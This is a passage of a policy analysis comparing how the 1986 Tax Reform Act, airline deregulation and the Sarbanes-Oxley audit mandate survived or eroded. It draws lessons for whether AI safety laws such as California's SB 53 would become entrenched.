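| 1985 | 50% | 20% | 46% | 8.7% |
| 1988 | 28% | 28% | 34% | 6.0% |
| 1993 | 39.6% | 28% | 35% | 5.9% |
| 2010 | 35% | 15% | 35% | 7.4% |
| 2017 | 39.6% | 20% | 35% | 8.5% |
| 2019 | 37% | 20% | 21% | 6.6% |

*Excludes a 3.8% surtax on high earners' investment income, in force since 2013.

The figures in the last column change with tax rates, even if every tax break stays the same. A $10,000 deduction saves a top-rate taxpayer $5,000 when the rate is 50% but only $2,800 when it is 28%. Rogers and Toder attribute most of the fall in the cost of deductions after 1986 to lower rates. Credits are better evidence of changes in the tax breaks themselves, since a credit takes the same sum off a tax bill whatever the rate. The cost of credits fell from 0.9% of GDP to 0.3%, largely because the investment credit had ended. Lower rates also explain part of the drop after 2017.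 Corporate tax expenditures fell from 1.3% of GDP to 0.4% in two years, and Calame and Toder identify the cut in the corporate rate as the main cause.

The measure also counts some changes the reformers wanted as erosion. The earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages, is a tax expenditure. Congress expanded it in the 1986 Act and again in 1990 and 1993, and relief for the working poor was one of the aims that united the original coalition.

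The series has no figures that reflect the 2025 law. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, which makes its own estimates, expects tax expenditures of $2.3 trillion in 2026. That is about 7% of the GDP projected by the Congressional Budget Office, but it isn't directly comparable with the 1985 figure because the methods differ.

### Why no constituency formed

Most households gained too little from the Act to notice. Mehrotra and Bayer cite an estimate that it raised after-tax income by 0.22% for the poorest tenth of the population and by 0.08% for the richest tenth. A household in the richest tenth with $100,000 after tax would have gained $80 a year.

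Many people did not believe they had gained. When Gallup asked in 1986 whether the Act had made the distribution of taxes fairer, 27% said it had and 20% said it had made it less fair. By 1990 the figures were 9% and 37%. The Act had made filing easier for some taxpayers, as the share who itemised their deductions fell from 39% to 28% in three years. But in 1990, 31% told Gallup that the Act had made paying taxes more complicated, and only 12% said it had made it less complicated. Fichtner and Feldman also report that the average household spent 27 hours on its taxes in 1989, up from 22 in 1982, but this comparison starts four years before the Act and so cannot isolate its effect.

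Some high earners had much more at stake, but the people who cared most about tax policy tended to care about only half of the bargain. People who wanted a low top rate had no particular reason to oppose a new deduction, and those who hated loopholes might be happy with a higher top rate. In 1986, advocates for the poor and for families had allied with people who wanted lower rates and fewer tax shelters, and they needed one another to pass a single bill. Afterwards each group could pursue its own aim, and sometimes undermined the others' aims in doing so.

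The groups that opposed the reform stayed organised, and those with the most at stake lost very little, because Congress kept the tax exemption for employer health insurance and the deductions for mortgage interest and most state and local taxes. The Tax Foundation's *A Brief History of Tax Expenditures* notes that the Act cut the real value of tax expenditures by about a third but did not significantly reduce their number. The economist Milton Friedman predicted before the final vote that lobbyists would soon bring back old loopholes and invent new ones.

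Those lobbyists also knew which committees to approach. Congress had abolished the airline regulator after deregulation, but the committees that wrote tax law kept the same powers and incentives after 1986. Patashnik complains, and Mehrotra and Bayer agree, that the Act did nothing to "raise the political transaction costs" of creating a loophole. Tax breaks were already easier to defend than spending. The Congressional Research Service (2015) observes that Congress oversees them so lightly that they can support activities that could not win direct funding.

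Stewart's history shows how much the reform depended on how a few people chose to run their committees. Changes to House rules in the 1970s had opened Ways and Means to outside pressure, and in 1981 the White House and House Democrats competed for votes by offering tax breaks. After 1984 Rostenkowski began closing the committee's drafting sessions to the public. Party leaders filled its vacant seats with more senior members, who were less afraid of losing an election. At crucial moments in 1986 the two chairmen settled matters in private. Stewart could not tell in 1991 whether these practices would last, and the Act did not require them to continue.

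### The departure of the architects

Most of the Act's architects had left office within about ten years. Packwood lost the Finance Committee chair in January 1987, when Democrats took control of the Senate. He regained it in 1995, then resigned from the Senate that autumn. Baker left the Treasury in August 1988 and Reagan left the White House the following January. Rostenkowski gave up his chair in May 1994 after a federal indictment and lost his seat in November. Bradley retired in January 1997.

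If any one departure mattered, it was probably Reagan's. He opposed higher income tax rates, and Wright's proposal made no progress while he was president. His successor accepted a higher top rate within two years. But the deficit could explain this change just as well. It rose from $150 billion in 1987 to $221 billion in 1990, and the Act had done nothing to reduce it. By later White House estimates, the Act, which was supposed to be revenue-neutral, was the second-largest tax cut of the decade.

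The other careers are harder to fit to the theory, because several of the architects helped to undo their own work. Darman returned to government as Bush's budget director and was a leading negotiator of the 1990 deal. Rostenkowski, who had called tax reform a "noble cause" but deficit reduction a "demand", steered the rate increases of 1990 and 1993 through his committee. Bradley voted for the 1993 increase. Architects who were still in office also could not always protect the Act. In 1989 the House voted for a capital gains tax cut over Rostenkowski's opposition, and the Act's equal treatment of wages and capital gains survived another year only because the Senate did not pass the cut.

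Tax expenditures grew after Rostenkowski and Packwood left Congress, from 6.0% of GDP in 1996 to 7.3% in 2001. But the election that removed Rostenkowski also gave Republicans control of Congress, and they wanted lower taxes on capital gains, while Clinton wanted new credits. One case is not enough to separate these causes. The departures probably affected when the Act eroded more than whether it did, since the deficits and the lobbying would have continued had the two men stayed.

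### What survived

Congress changed the corporate rate only once in the three decades before the 2017 law cut it to 21%, raising it by one point to 35% in 1993. In an article published during the 2017 debate, Brannon and Gray argued that Congress should make the deepest possible cut because another chance might not come for a generation. They attribute the rate's stability partly to budget rules and gridlock that made it hard to change, so its survival is weak evidence that it had defenders. The rate also underwent policy drift. The 1986 rate was in the lowest third among developed countries, but most of the others then cut theirs, which left the American rate among the highest.

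The limits on business tax breaks lasted better than those on personal ones. Tax expenditures for business fell from 2% of GDP in 1985 to 1% in 1988 and were still at about that level in 2010. Personal ones fell from 6.7% to 5% between 1985 and 1988 but had climbed back to 6.5% by 2010. Fichtner and Feldman were surprised to find that most of the preferences Congress closed in 1986 had never come back, including the deduction for two-earner couples and the use of passive losses outside housing. New tax breaks eroded the reform more than old ones did. The closed preferences may have stayed closed because ending a tax break can also end the business that depended on it. For example, promoters whose partnerships no longer saved anyone tax had few clients left to lobby for.

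The Act did help to build one large constituency, apparently by accident. Until 1993 the top individual rate was lower than the corporate rate, which encouraged owners to choose legal forms that let them report business profits as personal income. Brannon and Gray report that the number of these "pass-through" businesses tripled after 1986, while the number of ordinary corporations fell by a third. Pass-through owners had good reason to want low individual rates but no reason to want a broad tax base. In 2017 they received a 20% deduction, which will cost $76 billion in 2026.

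"Unraveling" may be too strong a word, because so much of the Act survived. Mehrotra and Bayer use it throughout, but explain in a footnote that they mean later laws pushed back the Act's advances "by a substantial degree", not that they reversed it completely. Elsewhere they call it "a temporary reform at best", which is hard to reconcile with the corporate rate. Graetz (2007) is harsher in *Tax Reform Unraveling*, writing that the changes had proved "neither revolutionary nor stable" and that experts now saw the Act as "a promise failed".

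Graetz, a tax lawyer and former Treasury official, judged the Act by a more demanding standard. He wanted to replace the income tax for most households with a tax on consumption, but the Act had strengthened the income tax. Mehrotra and Bayer list this among the causes of the Act's decline, though they concede that Congress might have filled a consumption tax with exemptions too. The Act's later record is better described as erosion than collapse. By 2010 tax expenditures had regained slightly more than half of what they lost after 1985, but the top individual rate was still well below 50%.

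### Making exemptions costly to grant

While the bill was before Congress, revenue neutrality meant that anyone who wanted to save a tax break had to find the money elsewhere in the package. Each favour therefore had a likely loser with a reason to object. The public's small interest in a broad tax base did not need its own lobby as long as existing lobbies had to compete with one another. This requirement ended when the bill passed. In 1990 Congress adopted a looser pay-as-you-go rule that let it fund a new tax break by raising rates, reversing the 1986 bargain of lower rates in exchange for fewer tax breaks.

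When a rule gives everyone a small benefit, the procedure for granting exemptions may therefore protect it better than popularity does, especially if each exemption visibly imposes a loss on another organised group. Fichtner and Feldman similarly suggest that a future tax reform might need institutional changes to keep new preferences out. But no Congress can bind the next one, as Brannon and Gray point out, so such a procedure would need defenders too.

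## Airline deregulation and the industry that adapted to it

The tax reformers of 1986 left Congress's tax committees largely unchanged. When Congress deregulated the airline industry in 1978, by contrast, it also scheduled the abolition of the agency that had protected airlines from competition. Since then, airlines have gone bankrupt, merged and taken public money in two national emergencies, but Congress has not restored federal control of domestic fares and routes.

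### The Civil Aeronautics Board and its critics

From 1938 to 1978, five presidential appointees on the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly between American cities and what they could charge, according to a history from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The major airlines had lobbied for this system, according to Levine's *Why Weren't the Airlines Reregulated?* (2006), and they benefited from it. The CAB reserved the busiest routes for "trunk carriers", the large airlines that flew between major cities, and licensed no new ones between 1938 and 1976. In the early 1970s it stopped considering applications for new routes.

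The system did have a public purpose. Mystal (2025), in *Who Gave Away the Skies to the Airlines?*, explains that an airline wanting a busy route such as New York to Chicago also had to serve places like Akron, Ohio, at a fixed fare, so passengers on the busy route subsidised the others. But because airlines could not compete on price, they competed on comfort and frequency. American Airlines put a piano bar in economy class, and planes flew little more than half full.

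Economists had criticised this arrangement since at least 1949, when Lucile Keyes published an attack on it. In 1962 Richard Caves found no evidence that large airline networks had lower costs, which removed one reason for keeping new airlines out. The most useful evidence came from California, where airlines that flew only within the state were outside the CAB's control. Levine in 1965 and William Jordan in 1970 showed that these airlines charged about half as much as the regulated ones and generally made a profit.

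### How the experts won

Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) in 1975. Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, organised them around a few factual questions, such as whether fares were too high. Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $18.75 to fly the 338 miles between San Francisco and Los Angeles, while airlines regulated by the CAB charged $41.67 for the 399 miles between Boston and Washington. Elizabeth Bailey, an economist who later sat on the CAB, describes Breyer's method in *Air Transportation Deregulation*.

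Breyer's staff then tested possible explanations for the fare difference. The two routes were about equally busy, and weather added no cost. But Pacific Southwest had 158 seats in a type of Boeing 727 where American had 121, and it filled more of them, so it carried about 95 passengers per flight to American's 67. The airlines' own trade association could explain only about $6 of a typical $20 to $30 difference in fares.

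Kennedy's subcommittee could investigate the CAB, but the power to write aviation law belonged to a subcommittee under Senator Howard Cannon, who opposed deregulation. Weingast (1981), in *Regulation, Reregulation, and Deregulation*, argues that Cannon changed sides because Kennedy had made the issue popular and might have taken it over. By early 1977 the two senators were sponsoring a bill together, and Presidents Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter had both endorsed reform.

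Every established airline except United opposed deregulation, as did the unions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Not-so-friendly skies*. Airport operators worried too, because they borrowed money against long leases with the existing airlines. The leading economic theory of regulation, which George Stigler and Sam Peltzman had developed in the 1970s, predicted that such groups would prevail.

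Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985) is the main account of why they did not. In a passage quoted by the Hoover Institution, Derthick and Quirk argue that politicians facing an urgent problem, such as high inflation, have no time to develop new policies and must choose from existing ideas. Economists had spent decades preparing one such idea, deregulation. McDonnell, in *What caused airline deregulation*, gives interest groups more credit, arguing that they and the economists' ideas worked together.

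The history of air cargo deregulation supports McDonnell's view. Federal Express and other cargo airlines wanted deregulation and lobbied for it, while the passenger airlines stayed out of the debate. Congress deregulated air cargo in November 1977, almost a year before passenger service, and Federal Express's share price nearly quadrupled between that October and December. Passenger deregulation had no comparable business lobby, so it is the better example of reform by an elite network.

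In 1977 Carter appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist who had written a leading treatise on regulation, to chair the CAB. Without waiting for a new law, the Board under Kahn let airlines offer more discount fares and began opening routes from underused airports. By 1978 fares were down and profits were up. Weingast calls this a "market test" for Congress, and thinks legislators would have passed something milder if the results had been bad.

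Congress also offered protection to people who expected to lose from deregulation. Tullock notes in *Achieving Deregulation* (1978) that the bill offered guarantees to airline employees and promised small towns continued service. Even the CAB's staff had less to fear than one might expect, since winding down the controls would keep them busy for several years.

### An agency with an end date

Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. Under the act's timetable, the CAB lost its power over routes at the end of 1981 and over fares in 1983, and closed in January 1985. The Department of Transportation took over its remaining work on international agreements and small communities. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate safety.

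Abolishing the CAB made regulation harder to restore. Before 1978, an airline could ask the CAB to refuse a competitor a route, and the Board had the staff, procedures and precedents to do so. After 1985, an airline seeking the same protection would first have had to persuade Congress to create a new agency. Opponents of deregulation could still appeal to Congress, whose committees kept a close interest in airlines. Levine, who had worked for Kahn at the CAB and later became an airline executive, joked that a complaint to Congress about hotels brought a polite letter, while a complaint about airlines brought threats of a hearing.

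New competitors arrived while the CAB was winding down. America West began flying in 1983, which it could not have done under the old rules, and in 2005 it took over US Airways, a much older company. Southwest had been flying since 1971, but only within Texas, and needed deregulation to become a national airline. By 2007 its market value was $10.5 billion, nearly as much as that of American and United combined.

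The older airlines rebuilt their businesses too. The CAB had awarded routes one at a time, mostly in long lines across the country. Once airlines could choose their own routes, they brought passengers from many cities into a central "hub" and put them on connecting flights. An airline that flies from one hub to 20 other cities can sell tickets between 210 pairs of cities. Several trunk carriers bought the smaller airlines that shared their hubs.

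Free pricing also made it worthwhile for airlines to invest in computerised reservation systems. They used these for "yield management", changing the price of each seat according to who was likely to buy it and when. For example, they required a Saturday-night stay for cheap tickets because few business travellers would accept one. Another Cato Institute paper cites an estimate of roughly 80,000 fare changes a day across the industry.

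A return to CAB rules would have made airlines' hubs and yield management systems less valuable. A hub airline would have needed permission to add or drop each route, and fares set by a distance formula would have left little use for yield management. Airlines could have moved their planes to other routes, but not their terminals, and they could not easily have sold a network of connecting flights. By the mid-1980s, even an airline that had opposed deregulation in 1978 therefore had something to lose from its reversal.

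Levine offers a different explanation for the reform's survival, which is that the industry was divided. In his view, 25 years of competition harmed airlines, unions and suppliers as a group, giving them strong reason to seek protection again. Regulation had made the airlines alike, so they had wanted similar things from the government. Deregulation let them follow different strategies, some of which succeeded, and they could no longer agree on what to ask for. He also describes the reform as popular, which would have made it hard for even a united industry to overturn.

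These explanations overlap, and a single case cannot separate them. Levine's may be more important, because it explains why airlines that were losing money under deregulation failed to end it. Sunk investment helps explain the divisions among airlines. An airline with a profitable hub and a new low-cost airline had both invested in the open market, but in ways that gave them different interests.

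The changes were large by the mid-2000s, according to *Airline Deregulation* (2006), a report by Bailey and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger traffic | Late 1970s level | About three times as high by the mid-2000s | GAO |
| Median fare, adjusted for inflation | 1980 level | Almost 40% lower in 2005 | GAO |
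| Average number of competitors per market | 2.2 in 1980 | 3.5 in 2005 | GAO |
| Low-cost airlines' market share | A few percent in 1980 | Nearly 30% in 2007 | Bailey |
| Share of seats filled | 50–55% in the decade before reform | Well over 70% by the 1990s | Bailey |

Fares were already declining before 1978, so deregulation did not cause the whole fall. To account for this, Severin Borenstein and Nancy Rose estimated the fares that the CAB's formula would have produced in 2005. Bailey reports that actual fares were about 30% lower, which saved passengers roughly $28 billion that year.

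### Crises that could have ended it

Calls for re-regulation began early, and Kahn answered them in *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?*. He argued that critics could not judge competition by the industry's later losses while ignoring its profitable years in 1978 and 1979. But profits became more cyclical after deregulation, as the GAO notes, and the finances of the large older airlines became more precarious. Braniff, Eastern and Pan American all went out of business. Even so, the re-regulation that Bailey describes from the late 1980s went no further than requiring honest flight schedules.

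The terrorist attacks of September 2001 were a harder test of deregulation, because the government closed American airspace and the whole industry needed money at once. Even before the attacks, analysts expected the airlines to lose $2 billion to $3 billion that year. Congress passed a rescue within eleven days, with $5 billion in direct aid and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, but it did not restore federal control of fares or routes.

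Lewinsohn (2005), in *Bailing Out Congress*, argues that legislators wanted to steady the industry briefly without saving every airline. The later spending is consistent with that argument. The government paid out $4.6 billion of the direct aid but guaranteed only $1.56 billion in loans, and the board that reviewed loan requests turned down almost $2 billion of them. Several large airlines later went bankrupt. When United and US Airways ended their pension plans, the federal pension insurer lost $10 billion and the plans' members lost more than $5 billion.

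The pension losses led the House to ask the GAO whether re-regulation would help. The GAO concluded that re-regulation would probably reverse much of what passengers had gained and would not save the pensions, and Congress kept the 1978 deregulation in place.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress gave airlines more than $50 billion to keep paying their staff. The Department of Transportation also required airlines that took the money to keep serving places on their existing networks. This rule resembled the CAB's route duties, but it ended after several months and did not restrict fares or new competitors.

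Such rescues may have helped deregulation survive. Congress could provide cash within days, so an airline in trouble had less need to campaign for a new regulator. If the rescues did help, the reform's survival depended partly on the industry's investments and partly on taxpayers' willingness to pay during emergencies.

Mergers have since reduced the number of large airlines. The debate over deregulation resumed in 2025 and 2026, and Mystal attacked the 1978 Act as the moment when Democrats abandoned the New Deal. Spirit Airlines, a low-cost carrier, collapsed in May 2026. Brownell (2026) recounts in *Joe Biden And Donald Trump Crushed Spirit Airlines In Rare Bipartisan Effort* that President Biden's Justice Department had earlier opposed a merger that might have saved the airline, and that President Trump proposed a $500 million loan in return for 90% of the company.

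Sitaraman (2026), in *How to Think About Spirit's Failure—and the Airline Crisis*, argues that if airlines such as Spirit can survive only through mergers or bailouts, the system itself has a problem. Congress seemed more interested in narrower disputes. A House subcommittee scheduled a June hearing on airline competition and regulation, where Shepardson (2026), in *Congress to hold hearing on US airline competition, regulation*, expected Republicans to blame Biden's competition policy for lost jobs and Democrats to attack Trump for weakening passenger protections. Spirit's failure removed one defender of open competition, but other low-cost airlines still wanted room to compete and asked the FAA to help them get Spirit's former take-off and landing slots, according to ch-aviation's *LCCs ask US FAA to facilitate access to ex-Spirit slots*.

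### Was it worth keeping?

Whether the reform lasted is a separate question from whether it was good. Its critics' first complaint is that the industry is too concentrated. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Airlines* describes it as an oligopoly that offers passengers few options and seeks public support after each major crisis. ITIF's *Comments to the Departments of Justice and Transportation Regarding Competition* (2025) replies that passengers choose among the airlines on a particular route, so competition should be measured by route, not by national market share. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, takes its route figures from a consultancy that usually works for airlines, but argues that the consultancy's analysis has to withstand scrutiny in court.

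Even on individual routes, competition has worked less well than the reformers expected. In the 1980s and 1990s, fares were typically about 20% higher at hubs where one airline carried at least half the passengers. Some economists had thought the threat of a new competitor would be enough to keep prices down, because an airline could easily move a plane to a profitable route. A former deregulator, writing in The American Prospect (1992), gives the example of World Airways, which could fly a plane between Newark and Los Angeles for as much as 20% less than American or United. World still disappeared from the market, because its larger rivals had national networks and could cut fares selectively. The hubs that made deregulation hard to reverse therefore also protected the big airlines from competitors.

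Smaller cities have more reason to complain than the averages suggest. Washington Monthly's *Terminal Sickness* (2012) argues that the CAB had ensured roughly equal service and prices for comparable cities, such as Cincinnati and Charlotte. Tullock had expected few towns to lose flights, since airlines served almost none of them at a loss, but some of that service depended on federal subsidies. The GAO found that fares had fallen less on short, lightly used routes than on long, busy ones.

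Workers also bore much of the losses. Continental, Northwest, United, US Airways and Delta all used bankruptcy to cancel labour contracts, shed pension obligations or both. The GAO attributed airline failures and pension losses partly to more efficient competitors, but also to bad management and weak pension rules. Passengers as a whole probably gained more than these groups lost. Workers' losses make Levine's puzzle harder to explain, because unions are the kind of organised group that one would expect to fight for the old system.

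### What an AI company would lose from repeal

Airline deregulation is a less encouraging precedent for AI safety laws than it first appears, because it removed a regulator, whereas those laws add duties. Once the CAB had closed, Congress could preserve deregulation by doing nothing. An AI safety law also stays on the books if legislators do nothing, but officials must keep enforcing it, and legislators could repeal it just by passing a new law, without having to rebuild an agency.

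Investment can still protect such a law, but only if repeal would make the investment less valuable. Airline hubs met this condition because their revenue depended on airlines being free to choose their routes. A company that has already spent money on a compliance department, however, might save money by closing it after repeal, because the department is a continuing expense.

Internal safety teams are therefore weak evidence of entrenchment. As Anthropic told California's legislators, leading developers were already doing much of what SB 53 requires, which suggests that many of these teams would exist without the law. Their members might object to repeal, but their employers could reassign them.

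Testing pipelines, the software and procedures a company uses to check each new model, are a more mixed case. They can find ordinary product faults as well as dangerous abilities, so a developer would have reasons to keep them even without the law. Once a company has built one, complying with the law also becomes cheaper, which gives the company less reason to fight the law but not necessarily a reason to defend it.

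Contracts that assume compliance could do more to protect the law. For example, a bank might agree to buy an AI service only if the developer maintains the safety framework that California requires, or an insurer might use the incident reports to set its prices. Repeal would force these companies to renegotiate or find the information elsewhere, which would give businesses outside the AI industry a stake in the law. The effect would be weaker if the parties could write the same duties into their own contracts. Outside evaluators whose fees depend on a legal mandate would resemble the new airlines of the 1980s even more closely.

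One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what a company would change in the year after repeal. If it would only stop filing reports, the law has not become hard to reverse. If it would have to redesign its products, renegotiate with customers or give up a line of business, it has a reason to defend the law.

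## The Sarbanes-Oxley audit rules and the professions that live by them

Since 2004, larger American public companies have had to pay an outside auditor to test the systems that keep their accounts accurate. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created this duty, and few companies buy the service unless the law requires it. Accounting firms would lose business if Congress repealed the rule. The reform thus has a constituency of service providers, who may defend it even when the investors it is meant to protect take little interest.

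The Act followed two accounting scandals. Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in outside partnerships. In June 2002 WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as investments. Arthur Andersen had audited both companies. In 2000 Enron paid the firm $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. A month after WorldCom's admission, the House passed the final bill by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0.

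### What the Act requires

Internal controls are the routines that stop errors and fraud from reaching a company's accounts. For example, a company may forbid the employee who approves a payment from also recording it. Section 404(a) of the Act requires managers to assess these controls every year and publish the result. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine and report on that assessment, a process accountants call attestation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, recounts the history of both rules in its proposal *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026).

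The Act also ended a system in which the accounting profession had largely policed itself. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that writes auditing standards and inspects and can fine the firms that audit public companies. The SEC appoints the board's five members and approves its rules and budget. Fees on public companies and brokers fund the board, so it does not need annual funding from Congress.

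### How a duty became a business

In 2003 the SEC estimated that section 404 would cost the average company about $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee. Two years later Financial Executives International, an association of corporate finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies and reported an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the surveyed companies were large, with average revenue of $5 billion, and their total included $1.3 million for the auditor. The association's members also paid these bills and wanted them cut. Even so, the SEC had plainly underestimated what large companies would spend.

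About 70% of the spending in that survey went to outsiders, including auditors, consultants and software suppliers. New businesses formed to compete for this money. Robert Half, a staffing company, started the consultancy Protiviti in 2002 with more than 700 people from Andersen's internal audit and risk business. SOXHUB, a software company, opened in 2014 to help companies manage their section 404 work. It later renamed itself AuditBoard and added other products, and in 2024 an investment firm agreed to buy it for more than $3 billion.

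The share of an auditor's income that depends on section 404(b) is harder to estimate, because companies report their total audit fees without separating out attestation. The SEC collected three estimates. A 2017 study found that attestation raised audit fees by 8.8%, or about $100,000 a year. In 2019 the SEC itself estimated the total cost of attestation at $210,000. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office examined 98 companies that had lost their exemption and found that their audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 in the year of the change, though attestation probably explained only part of the increase.

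Very few exempt companies buy attestation voluntarily. The share never rose much above 7% between 2005 and 2011, and the SEC estimates that it was below 6% in 2024. These companies may undervalue attestation, since some of the benefit goes to investors and the market as a whole. But auditors would probably lose most of this business if the mandate were repealed.

In the airline industry, the regulated companies had invested in the new system. Under section 404(b), auditors did much of the investing, while their clients paid recurring fees. The auditors therefore had good reason to defend the mandate against their clients, a larger group with good reason to attack it. Audit mandates for AI developers could produce the same split.

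### Two decades of exemptions

The clients have won most of the later disputes over the rules. In 2007 the PCAOB replaced its first standard for these audits with a less demanding one, which let auditors concentrate on the riskiest parts of a company's accounts and rely more on other people's testing. Congress and the SEC then began to exempt whole classes of companies from the audits, measuring size mainly by "public float", the market value of the shares that insiders do not hold.

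| Year | Change | Companies affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Lighter PCAOB auditing standard | All companies subject to attestation |
| 2010 | Exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act | Public float below $75 million |
| 2012 | Exemption in the JOBS Act | Most newly listed companies with revenue below $1 billion (now $1.235 billion), for up to five years |
| 2020 | SEC redefinition of filing categories | Revenue below $100 million and public float below $700 million |
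| 2026 | SEC proposal | Public float below $2 billion, and all newly listed companies for five years |

The early changes took little existing work from auditors. The SEC had repeatedly postponed the rule for the smallest companies since 2003, so they had never had to buy an attestation when Congress exempted them in 2010. The delays had also given accounting firms little reason to build a business around these companies. The 2012 exemption covered companies that had recently gone public or had yet to do so. The 2020 change, by contrast, released companies that were already paying for attestations. In 2011, SEC staff had studied companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million and recommended keeping the requirement for them, but the 2020 rule exempted many of them.

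Costs had meanwhile fallen, which weakened the case for exemptions. The finance chiefs' association reported that average spending on section 404 fell 23% in 2006, to $2.9 million, before the lighter standard of 2007. Companies had already paid many of their start-up costs. The SEC's staff found that costs fell significantly further after the new standard.

The wording of the 2010 exemption made later exemptions easier. Congress exempted any company that was not an "accelerated filer", a category the SEC defines and had created to set filing deadlines. The SEC could therefore exempt more companies from section 404(b) by changing the definition, without asking Congress to amend the Act.

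In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much larger exemption from attestation, as part of chairman Paul Atkins's plan to "make IPOs great again" (an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public). The SEC estimated that 1,596 more companies would be exempt, about 60% of those now subject to the requirement. It argued that investors had little to lose overall, because the companies gaining any relief under the proposal represent only about 6% of the market's public float.

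Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC that many of these companies could not plausibly be called small. GE Vernova, an energy equipment maker with a public float of $144 billion, would be exempt because it separated from General Electric less than five years ago, even though it already has its controls audited. Georgiev also doubts that Congress gave the SEC the authority to exempt most public companies from rules designed for public companies, which suggests that a final rule could face a court challenge.

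### Who came to the rule's defence

Accounting firms wanted to protect more than $400 million in fees from the proposal, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). That is about $250,000 per company, using the SEC's count of companies. The potential loss shows why firms might lobby, but their letters to the SEC are better evidence that they did.

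The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) defended attestation as a meaningful protection for investors and opposed the five-year exemption for new companies of any size. The center, the trade body for firms that audit public companies, had also alerted its newsletter's readers to the proposal ten days before the deadline for comments. RSM US (2026), an accounting firm with nearly 18,000 staff, warned that if too few clients remained to support their specialists and quality systems, some firms might leave the attestation market, and fewer people would then learn to do the work. This warning resembles Patashnik's argument about investments that pay off only if a policy continues, and RSM, which had made such an investment, was using it to oppose a rollback.

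RSM also told the SEC that clients would save less than expected, because modern accounting systems are so complex that auditors often have to test controls anyway to approve the accounts. This is in some tension with its claim about firms leaving. If most of the testing continued, firms would lose less revenue and have less reason to leave.

Both organisations were open to changing the rule. The center suggested more targeted reforms, and RSM accepted raising the thresholds for inflation. RSM's concession would be modest, since adjusting the $75 million threshold for inflation since 2002 would leave it below $150 million.

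Groups with no audit fees at stake also opposed the proposal. Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to the Regulators* (2026) describes a joint letter in which 49 investors, unions and public interest organisations objected to the loss of attestation and to cuts in the disclosure of executive pay. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, pointed to the SEC's own admission that investors would lose information. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group that had pressed in 2006 for a lighter section 404, asked the SEC to look again at the effects of exempting more companies, including every new one.

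Company directors who sit on audit committees, which hire and oversee the auditor, also defended attestation in a letter. But they wrote it through a council that advises the Center for Audit Quality (2026), so their support is not independent of the profession. NASBA (2026), which represents the state boards that license accountants, objected that today's largest private companies already have sophisticated reporting before they list and do not need a five-year transition.

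These letters show that the rule has active defenders, but not that the defenders are winning. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) commended the SEC for the proposal, and Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) reports that corporate managers have long reviled the mandate as costly. The SEC's *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026) lists a meeting between SEC officials and an outside group on 9 November, almost four months after the comment deadline.

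### The board that survived and changed

The PCAOB has come close to abolition twice. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, a free-market group and a small Nevada accounting firm that the PCAOB had inspected asked the courts to strike down the board. Only the SEC could remove board members, and only for good cause. The president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this double protection left the president with too little control.

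The Act had no clause to preserve the rest of the law if a court struck down one part, so the challengers could hope to eliminate the whole board. The Court struck down only the members' protection from dismissal, so the PCAOB kept its powers but the SEC could now dismiss its members at will. The SEC removed the board's chairman in 2021, and his successor, Erica Williams, resigned at Atkins's request in July 2025.

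The second threat came from Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The bill was going through a special procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. In June the Senate's parliamentarian advised that the PCAOB clause did not qualify, because its effect on the budget was incidental to its main purpose, and senators dropped it. Because a procedural rule saved the board, the episode provides little evidence of how strong its supporters were.

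The board still operates in late 2026, but under new leaders it is loosening its supervision of auditors. In June it proposed to rescind parts of the quality control standards it had adopted in 2024. One of those parts would have required the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August the board announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

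Critics want opposite things from the board. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Christina Ho, who had recently left the board, called for structural reform, while Senator Elizabeth Warren urged it to strengthen its inspections and enforcement. Meanwhile, the board continues its ordinary work. In November it proposed new rules on the "comfort letters" that auditors write for banks selling a company's shares or bonds, according to Bramwell's *PCAOB Proposes to Update Rules on Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026).

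### Do auditors defend the purpose or the fees?

People paid to carry out a rule may defend only the parts that pay them. What audit firms have asked of their own regulator gives this objection some support. In May 2026, two months before it defended attestation to the SEC, RSM told the PCAOB that its inspectors should look at auditors' judgement in critical areas and not at "documentation formalities or minor technical departures". Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* found that many firms favoured restructuring the inspections. Better-targeted inspections might well catch more bad audits, so the request is not proof of bad faith. But the firms wanted more flexibility for themselves while supporting a strict duty on their clients.

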